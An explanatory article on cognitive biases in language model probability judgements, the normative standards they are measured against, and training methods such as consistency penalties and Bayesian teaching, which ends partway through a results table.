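# Correcting language models' judgement biases by training against normative benchmarks

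## What a judgement bias is and what it is measured against

Large language models are computer programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to write and to program, but also to make uncertain judgements, such as how likely a borrower is to default or what a used car should cost. Some of the models' errors resemble human ones. Psychologists have documented such errors, called biases, since the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates often miss in a predictable direction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 of these biases and found every one of them in at least some of the models.

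Researchers now try to correct these errors through training. To do this they need a benchmark, meaning a standard of correct judgement to train towards, and choosing one is difficult.

A judgement bias is a systematic deviation of estimates or probabilities, in a predictable direction, from a stated standard. Most of the difficulty is in the standard. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar definition for bias in general, including loaded dice and unfair judges: a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A reviewer of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people once believed the sun goes round the earth because their evidence pointed that way, and that they were wrong but not biased. Their belief departed from the truth but fit the evidence they had, so it can be called biased or unbiased as long as the standard is stated.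 Which standard should be the target is a separate dispute.

### Bias, noise, ignorance and prejudice

A forecast can be wrong without being biased. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin game to separate the possible causes. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should say 0.25 every time. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail, which still averages 0.25. The first forecaster knows less than the second, but neither makes a mistake.

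A third forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. She says 0.6 after a first head and 0 after a tail. Her forecasts are biased because over many rounds they average 0.3, which is higher than the true probability of 0.25. A fourth forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first toss of the game. He says 0.5 or 0, and his average is correct at 0.25, but his forecasts are noisy because they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

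Satopää and colleagues consider it arguably impossible to tell from one event whether a forecast of 0.6 comes from bias or from noise. The problem applies to language models because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A test for bias therefore needs many questions, and preferably many runs of each.

In everyday speech, "bias" often means prejudice, as when a referee favours one team. Prejudice is judged against a standard of impartiality, or treating like cases alike. A model could have a judgement bias without prejudice if it treated every loan applicant alike but overrated all of their chances of repaying. Research on gender and political bias in language models is a large, separate field with other standards.

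### Four biases

Someone is overconfident when their stated probabilities of being right are higher, on average, than the share of their answers that are right. If a man at a pub quiz says he is 90% sure of each of his twenty answers and fourteen are correct, his stated confidence should have averaged 70%.

Anchoring occurs when a number mentioned beforehand pulls a later numerical estimate towards it. Suppose two visitors at a fair guess how many sweets are in a jar. The one who has just bought raffle ticket 812 guesses higher than the one with ticket 47, although the ticket numbers are unrelated to the number of sweets.

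The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group, before considering evidence about the particular case. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for updating on evidence, prescribes how much weight to give the base rate, and base-rate neglect is giving it less. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test gives the right result for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, the test flags about 100 healthy people and the one sick person, so a woman who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. If she concludes that she is almost certainly ill, she is neglecting the base rate.

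Extrapolation bias means giving recent changes too much weight when forecasting the next one. For example, a shopkeeper sells twice as many umbrellas in a rainy week as in the week before, and orders stock as if sales will double again.

### One start-up and five standards

The umbrella order will soon prove to be a mistake, and the test result has a computable answer. Most questions people ask a model are less clear-cut. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that a small American software company that opened last month will still be in business in five years. Whether that is too high depends on which of five standards a researcher applies.

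A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability, whether or not it fits the world. The model's 70% is coherent if the model also gives 30% to the company closing within five years and at least 70% to its lasting three years, since every company that lasts five years has lasted three. But an answer of 5%, with 95% for closure, would also be coherent, so a coherence check can show that answers conflict but not which answer is right.

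A rational benchmark is an answer computed from a known probability model, and it does give a number. For the base rate, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 44.3% of the establishments in the information industry that opened in March 2013 were still operating five years later. Suppose further that the company has already signed a large customer, and that 60% of the companies that survive start out with such a contract, against 30% of those that close. (Those two percentages are invented.) Bayes' rule then works in odds:

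- The odds of survival before the evidence are 0.443 / 0.557, or about 0.80.
- The contract is twice as common among survivors, so the odds double to about 1.59.
- Odds of 1.59 correspond to a probability of 1.59 / 2.59, or 61%.

This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the inputs are open to question because, outside made-up exercises, the probability model is not really known. The five-year rate for the whole private sector was 50.6%, and using that as the base rate changes the answer to 67%. Axios (2025) reported newer federal data for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, with a national rate of 51.6% and state rates ranging from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia.

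The realised outcome is what actually happened, used as the label for an earlier forecast. The label is 0 if the company closes in its fourth year and 1 if it is still open after five years. This label is attractive because nobody has to choose a base rate to get it. But a closure in year four does not show that 61% was a bad forecast when the company opened. Researchers who train on outcomes therefore use many questions and a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the forecaster reports its actual probability estimate.

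A forecast can also be measured against a combination of other forecasters' estimates. If five analysts give 35, 40, 50, 55 and 70%, for example, their average is 50%. How good this standard is depends on how the estimates are combined. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found in data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that prediction markets and Bayesian methods reduce both noise and bias and extract more information, while simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. So if all five analysts are too optimistic about software companies, their average will be too high.

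The last candidate for a benchmark is what people typically answer. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding, and a third gave it 10 in 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of 5.9. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner. The survey did not define success or set a time limit, so the comparison is rough, but this looks like overconfidence on a large scale. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human survey respondents would want it to reproduce the 8.1, while someone deciding whether to lend the owner money would want a realistic estimate instead.

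| Standard | "Correct" answer | The model's 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | any, if the other answers fit it | acceptable, with 30% for closure |
| Rational benchmark (information industry) | 61% | 9 points too high |
| Realised outcome, company closes | 0% | 70 points too high |
| Realised outcome, company survives | 100% | 30 points too low |
| Average of the five analysts | 50% | 20 points too high |
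| Typical owner, about their own business | 81% | 11 points too low |
| Typical owner, about a similar business | 59% | 11 points too high |

A deviation counts as a bias only if it recurs across many cases. If the model gave such answers for hundreds of start-ups, a researcher could truthfully report that it is too optimistic about new businesses, too pessimistic, or neither, depending on which row of the table the answers are compared with. Training that removes the deviation from one row can widen the deviation from another.

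### Calibration

A single outcome is always 0 or 1, so it can never match a forecast of 70%. A large set of outcomes can. Calibration is the property that, of all claims given probability p, a share p turn out true. Here is an invented record of 180 forecasts:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
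| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

This forecaster is well calibrated for unlikely events and overconfident about likely ones: of the events given 90%, only 72% happened.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In the coin game, the forecaster who sees nothing and always says 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, and so is the one who sees the first toss, although the second is far more useful. Poor calibration does not prove bias, because noise alone can produce it. The noisy forecaster in that game says 0.5 in half of the rounds, and two heads come up in only a quarter of those. He would look overconfident there in a calibration table, even though his forecasts are right on average. So when a model's calibration improves after training, the training may have removed noise rather than bias.

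### Where training could create or remove a bias

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict the next word (or fragment of a word) over trillions of words of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the right word more likely. People wrote most of that text, and it contains their biased judgements, such as founders' certainty that they will succeed or market columnists' belief that every rise will continue. A model that predicts such text well has learned these biases along with the grammar. The text also includes statistics textbooks, so pretraining could also help the model correct these biases.

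Post-training is all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on prompts paired with target answers. If the people who write the targets always sound certain, the model can learn to sound certain too. Targets computed with Bayes' rule could instead teach it to take base rates into account. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer, and people may well prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. A developer could also reward forecasts for accuracy instead.

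In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning affects a model's biases more. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting models for 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. For anchoring, one prompt asks how much of a resource to allocate, and the other asks the same question after first asking whether the share will be more than 74%.

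Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly groups separate, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, and suggest that developers may do better to intervene at that stage.

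That conclusion deserves some caution. A score of 0.104 is low, so even the better grouping is loose. More importantly, the fine-tuning data were general collections of instructions, not designed to counter a bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where biases come from, but much weaker evidence about whether training against a benchmark can remove them.

### How models do without such training

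In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary models, without further training, depart from one standard of rationality. A rational response follows Bayes' rule in beliefs and expected utility in choices, which means picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value. They asked twelve models sixteen classic experimental questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and put each question to each model 100 times. The models came from four families: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each family supplied a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one, all released between 2022 and 2024 and so well behind those of late 2026. The researchers sorted every response as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or other.

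In the first version of one preference question, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for $1,000 more or nothing. In the second, presented separately, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip that loses you $1,000 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this pattern in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did.

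By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Stronger models reasoned more correctly about what is true, but their preferences were more like people's. Across the families, the newer large models' share of rational answers was about 41 percentage points higher than the older ones' on belief questions and about 23 points lower on preference questions. Large models' share was 24 points higher than small models' on belief questions and 33 points lower on preference questions.

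The judgement biases defined above all concern beliefs, so this is mostly good news, with some exceptions. Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer to the anchoring question in every run, and Claude 3 Opus gave it in 57% of runs. On base-rate neglect, Claude 3 Opus never answered rationally, but only 10% of its answers matched the human error. The rest were wrong in other ways, so a researcher looking only for the human error would have missed most of the model's mistakes.

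The questions are also famous, so a model could remember the textbook answers. Bini and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by generating new random series. They showed the models a chart of the first 40 values and asked for forecasts. The three large models that could read charts forecast the next value about correctly, so their skill is not just recall. Their smaller versions expected past movements to persist more than they really did, and the large models made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead.

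Bini and colleagues guess that human feedback in post-training makes the models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power improve their beliefs. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) complicates the first guess. In seven models released in 2025 or later, it found anchoring in the human direction, but four of the other five biases ran opposite to people's in every model. It suggests heavy training on human preferences as one possible reason, so the two papers attribute opposite effects to similar training. Both explanations are conjectures, and the newer result could change with other questions because it rests on only five test items per bias. A reversed bias is still a bias when measured against any standard except the typical human answer, and checking only for human errors would miss it.

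Bini and colleagues also tested whether prompting could correct these biases, which would make retraining unnecessary. Telling the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, the latter only weakly significant. On three of the preference questions, they also added more help to that instruction. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human error, with advice to avoid those errors, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

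## Consistency among a model's own probabilities

Coherence is the only standard applied to the start-up that can be tested without information from outside the model. The others need a base rate, an outcome, a panel of analysts or a survey of owners. To test coherence, a researcher just has to ask the model several related questions and compare the answers with each other. This works even for events whose outcomes aren't known yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 such tests from questions that resolve in 2028.

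They use ten rules. Here are four of them, applied to the start-up, with invented answers that break each one:

| Rule | Requirement | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | an event and its opposite add up to 100% | survives 70%, closes 45% |
| Conjunction | two events together are no likelier than either alone | finds an investor 40%, finds an investor and survives 50% |
| Addition | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | survives 70%, finds an investor 40%, at least one of these 80%, both 20% |
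| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B) | survives 70%, finds an investor 40%, survives with an investor 80%, survives without one 50% |

Each number in the addition row looks plausible on its own, but the first two add up to 110% and the last two to 100%. In the bottom row, combining the parts gives a 62% chance of survival, not 70%.

A small inconsistency may be only noise, so Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if it is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Even so, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini broke the complement rule on 58% of the pairs they built from questions on forecasting websites.

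### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for obeying these rules is about gambling. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and runs as follows:

1. To give an event probability p is to regard p dollars as a fair price, for buyer and seller alike, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
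2. Someone who regards several trades as fair one by one should regard them as fair together.
3. If the prices break the axioms of probability, some set of trades at those prices loses for certain. If they obey the axioms, no set does.
4. It is irrational to regard a certain loss as a fair trade.
5. So probabilities ought to obey the axioms.

De Finetti proved the premise that inconsistent probabilities expose a bettor to certain loss. A violation of the complement rule shows how. At the model's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the company survives costs 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if it closes costs 45 cents. A trader sells the model both for $1.15. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents whether or not the company survives. If the two prices had added up to 85 cents, the trader would have bought both tickets from the model instead.

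*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a share's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. A trader who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would make 1.1 cents for certain.

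The main objection is that this argument concerns gambling, not belief. Someone can think an event 70% likely and still refuse to bet, or agree to buy a bet that pays $1 only at 60 cents and sell it only at 80. A practical harm such as losing money also does not obviously show that a belief fits the evidence badly. A language model has no money to lose, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected. A defender can reply that the loss only illustrates the error: the model's probabilities imply that a guaranteed dollar is worth $1.15, which is a mistake even if nobody exploits it.

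In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence that doesn't rely on bets. It compares the accuracy of forecasts, which can be measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. Lowering the earlier 70% and 45% by 7.5 points each makes them add up to 100%. The total squared error then falls from 0.2925 to 0.2813 if the company survives, and from 0.7925 to 0.7813 if it closes, so the coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens, and that a coherent set has none. So a forecaster who aims at the truth ought to be coherent.

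### Whether the argument applies to language models

It is unclear whether a language model aims at the truth. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish breaking a norm from not being subject to it. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether coherence norms apply to a language model depends on how developers trained it. Falsehood is a defect in a belief but not in something merely imagined. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained serve to predict text, and the text contradicts itself. Such a model could give more than 50% to both a claim and its denial and still be doing its job, so coherence norms do not apply to it. Fine-tuning for truthfulness gives the internal states a new function, and Joyce's argument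 then applies to the model as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the states represent the world, and they concede that human feedback may reward only what the raters believe to be true.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a result that supports the point about pretraining. Suppose two writers produce equal amounts of text, and the first always asserts a claim that the second always denies. The first wrote 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after a casual one. Both numbers are correct predictions of the text, but they are incoherent as answers to the same question, and more data of the same kind would not fix this.

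Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes a claim by asking whether it is true and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Their conclusion does not cover the probabilities a model states in its answer, which most tests of judgement bias use. Stated probabilities should be coherent for a simpler reason, which is that a lender who gets 70% for a business's survival and 45% for its closure cannot act on both, whatever the model believes. Hofweber and colleagues also hold that Bayes' rule does not yet bind models as a rule for changing beliefs over time, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence.

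### How coherent models are

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' answers often broke probability identities in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. Andrews and Sarkar found large differences among 15 newer models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events in the next day's return on a share, with each question in a separate session. By exploiting inconsistencies in the answers, a bettor could guarantee an average profit per dollar staked of 0.2 cents against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its incoherence almost vanished when it got all 14 questions in one prompt.

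In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models a harder test based on the rule of total probability. In one item, news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate sessions, the model must give the chance that one newspaper is a careful source (the correct answer is 25.8%), the chance of closure if it is careful (11.4%) and if it is careless (37.4%), and the overall chance of closure (30.7%). For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the overall chance each model gave differed from the one implied by its other three answers by less than two percentage points on average. Answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially incoherent and remained so when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove the incoherence.

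In every model, a larger gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts went with a larger error. This is partly arithmetic, since two different estimates of one quantity cannot both be right. But the gap does not show which estimate is wrong. The direct answer was more often wrong for Gemini, and the calculated one for Haiku.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use the complement rule to look for a bias with a direction. Their test set, from July 2026, has 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and the like. For each scenario they ask a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure, both from 0 to 100. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar, and the two questions are how likely the student is to pass and how likely not to pass. The score for each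 pair, which they call skew, is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Cho and Koshiyama read a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of 16 models from eight providers, 14 had a positive skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative skew. The skew varied far more between models than between languages. As a control, the researchers added 15 items with a stated or easily computed probability, such as an admission rate of 25%. Every model had zero skew on these items, so the skew arises only when a model has to form its own estimate.

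They also compared eleven base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat versions their developers made from them by post-training:

| Model | Base skew | Chat skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
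| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew of every Qwen model and raised it for every Llama model. The Gemma and Mistral results come from one pair each, and the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines whether the bias is positive or negative. The table supports only the weaker claim that the model family predicts the direction of the change, because some Qwen chat models end up with positive skew and others with negative. Post-training moved five of the eleven models closer to coherence and six further from it. Itzhak and colleagues traced biases mainly to pretraining, but a developer's full post-training can evidently change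 a model's probabilities a good deal.

### Optimism or overstatement

Skew probably does not measure optimism, because its formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two events alike. A model that gives a venture a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure has a skew of +15. A model that reverses those two probabilities has the same skew, although it rates failure as more likely than success.

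Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that puts a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The formula gives 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimism, although most readers would take the model's answers for optimism.

A positive skew means that a model rates an event as likelier when asked about it directly than when asked about its opposite. Optimism could cause that, but so could a habit of overstating whatever the question mentions. To separate the two, Cho and Koshiyama compare the average answer to each kind of question with 50. Classical optimism, in their terms, means success above 50 and failure below it. They give the figures for six models:

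| Model | Average answer for success | Average answer for failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

None of the six models shows classical optimism. The two GPT models and Gemini Flash 3 are above 50 on both questions, which looks more like overstatement. Haiku and Gemini Pro are below 50 on success and above 50 on failure, the pattern Cho and Koshiyama assign to pessimism, although both count as optimistic by their skew.

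Comparing the average with 50 does not show whether the models are optimistic either, because 50 is not the correct answer. If 65% of such ventures succeed, an average of 57% is too low. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can say which answers are too high. Cho and Koshiyama also changed the person in the scenario to "you" or a friend, which moved the results of the two models they tested by less than two points. This is some evidence against flattery, but the results would also stay about the same if a model overstated the probability of whatever it was asked about. A better control would use pairs in which neither event is good or bad, such as whether a committee will meet in the morning or the afternoon. If the answers for those pairs also add up to more than 100, optimism is not needed to explain the skew.

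The same problem affects their test of whether a prompt can remove the bias. They warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare this fall with the model's skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But a change in the average estimate can't be compared directly with the skew. If the average covers both questions of each pair, a fall of 3.6 points lowers the skew by 7.2. And a model that followed the warning exactly, by lowering its success estimates and raising its failure estimates by the same amount, would keep the same skew.

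No refinement of the formula would fix this, because the complement rule only requires the two probabilities to sum to 100%. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would have a skew of zero. OptimismBench provides good evidence that models' answers to paired questions are incoherent, and that post-training affects the way they are incoherent. Finding out whether a model is too hopeful requires comparing its probabilities with outcomes or base rates.

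### Coherent and wrong

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster gives 80% for rain and 20% for dry weather every day. Her probabilities sum to 100%, so a coherence check would not correct them, but her average Brier score is 0.46 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives 35% for rain and 75% for dry weather. His probabilities sum to 110%, yet his average score is 0.2125, less than half of hers. Subtracting five percentage points from each of his answers makes them coherent and, in this case, equal to the actual frequencies, which lowers his score to 0.21.

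More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the fifteen models in Andrews and Sarkar, the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But better models are probably better at both, so this does not show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried making GPT-4o-mini more coherent without training. They asked it about an event and its opposite, then replaced the two answers with a coherent compromise. The answers became more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This is compatible with Joyce's theorem, which guarantees an improvement only for the pair as a whole. That improvement can be small. In the rain example, it is only 0.0025 per question when the sum is ten points off.

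### Training for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer alone, so it can miss a contradiction between two answers that each look reasonable. They propose scoring groups of related answers together. They also warn that a model could satisfy a consistency score with useless answers. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything obeys the complement rule. They therefore recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training.

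Dragonevskiy encountered this problem when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. One version was trained only to answer factual questions correctly, and another had the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its answers. The penalty applied to pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, or of the same claim as a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question. On new claims, the original model's probabilities for a claim and its negation typically added up to a total 47 points away from 100%. Training on facts alone increased this gap to 66 points, while adding the penalty reduced it to less than one point. But two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, producing some answers of 50% and others that were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

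In a second experiment on the same model, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on claims whose truth was known and reduced the weight of the penalty. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard set in advance. The miss stayed below one point, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for the version trained on facts alone. The Brier score may not explain all of the improvement, because this time Dragonevskiy also kept the best intermediate version from each run. The penalty also had an effect, since with the Brier score alone, answers in the two formats differed as much as they did without either. Results were similar on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, but one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed until Dragonevskiy changed the settings.

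Training of this kind can make a small model's answers agree across negations and wordings, at least for simple factual claims. The information about which claims are true came from the facts and the Brier score. The penalty alone cannot provide it, because a trader could not make a certain profit by betting against a model that gives 95% to a false claim and 5% to its negation.

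## Bayes' rule as a training target

When the probability model behind a question is known, Bayes' rule can be used to work out which probabilities are right, which a penalty for incoherence cannot do. A researcher can then write a short program that applies the rule exactly and train a language model to imitate the program's answers.

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They trained three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

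### Guessing a traveller's preferences

In their task, a language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller chose. The traveller never states any preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices. Textbook problems about medical tests are easier in this respect because they state the probabilities to be combined.

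Each simulated traveller is a set of four weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, a flight's value to the traveller is

utility = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price,

and the traveller always takes the flight with the highest utility. There are 625 combinations of weights. Qiu and colleagues leave out the traveller who is indifferent to everything, which leaves 624.

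The program that the models imitate, which they call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving each of the 624 possible travellers the same probability. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choice) = P(choice | weights) × P(weights) / P(choice).

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is 1 if a traveller with those weights would have made the observed choice and 0 otherwise. An update therefore gives probability 0 to every traveller who would have chosen differently and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For its next recommendation, the program averages the remaining travellers' weights in proportion to their probabilities and picks the flight with the highest utility under that average.

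We can work through a smaller version by hand. Suppose only price and duration matter and there are four possible travellers, each with a probability of 25%. Flight 1 is cheap and slow (price 0.1, duration 0.9), Flight 2 is expensive and fast (0.9, 0.1), and Flight 3 is in between (0.4, 0.4).

| Weights (price, duration) | Utility of Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Would choose | Probability before | After |
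|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.40 | Flight 1 | 25% | 50% |
| −1, −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.95 | −0.60 | Flight 1 | 25% | 50% |
| −1, −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 | Flight 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0, −1 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.40 | Flight 2 | 25% | 0% |

The average weights at the start are −0.75 for price and −0.625 for duration. These give the three flights utilities of −0.64, −0.74 and −0.55, so the program recommends Flight 3. The traveller takes Flight 1, which rules out the last two rows. Each of the other two now has a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, and the average weights become −1 and −0.25. The choice shows that this traveller wants a low price, but the weight on duration is still uncertain.

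The Bayesian Assistant first recommended Flight 3, although only one of the four travellers would have chosen it and two would have chosen Flight 1. The program picks the flight with the highest expected utility, which can be a compromise that few travellers would choose, but Qiu and colleagues score accuracy by whether the recommendation matches the traveller's choice. A program that always picked the most probable choice would do at least as well on average, so the Bayesian Assistant is not strictly the upper limit on accuracy that they take it to be.

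### Imitating the guesses or the true choices

Qiu and colleagues tested each model on new sets of flights after every round. Random picks would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The three small models scored 37 or 38% after five rounds and had hardly improved since the first. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, and human participants, who dealt with only some of the travellers, reached 47%. Giving Gemma thirty rounds instead of five did not help. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

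The researchers generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 travellers, or 6,240 in total. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations, and a second copy on conversations in which every recommendation was the flight the traveller chose. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations were wrong about 40% of the time, mostly in the early rounds.

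They then tested both copies on flights and on two tasks that were not in the training. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

| Task | Model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
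| Hotels | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

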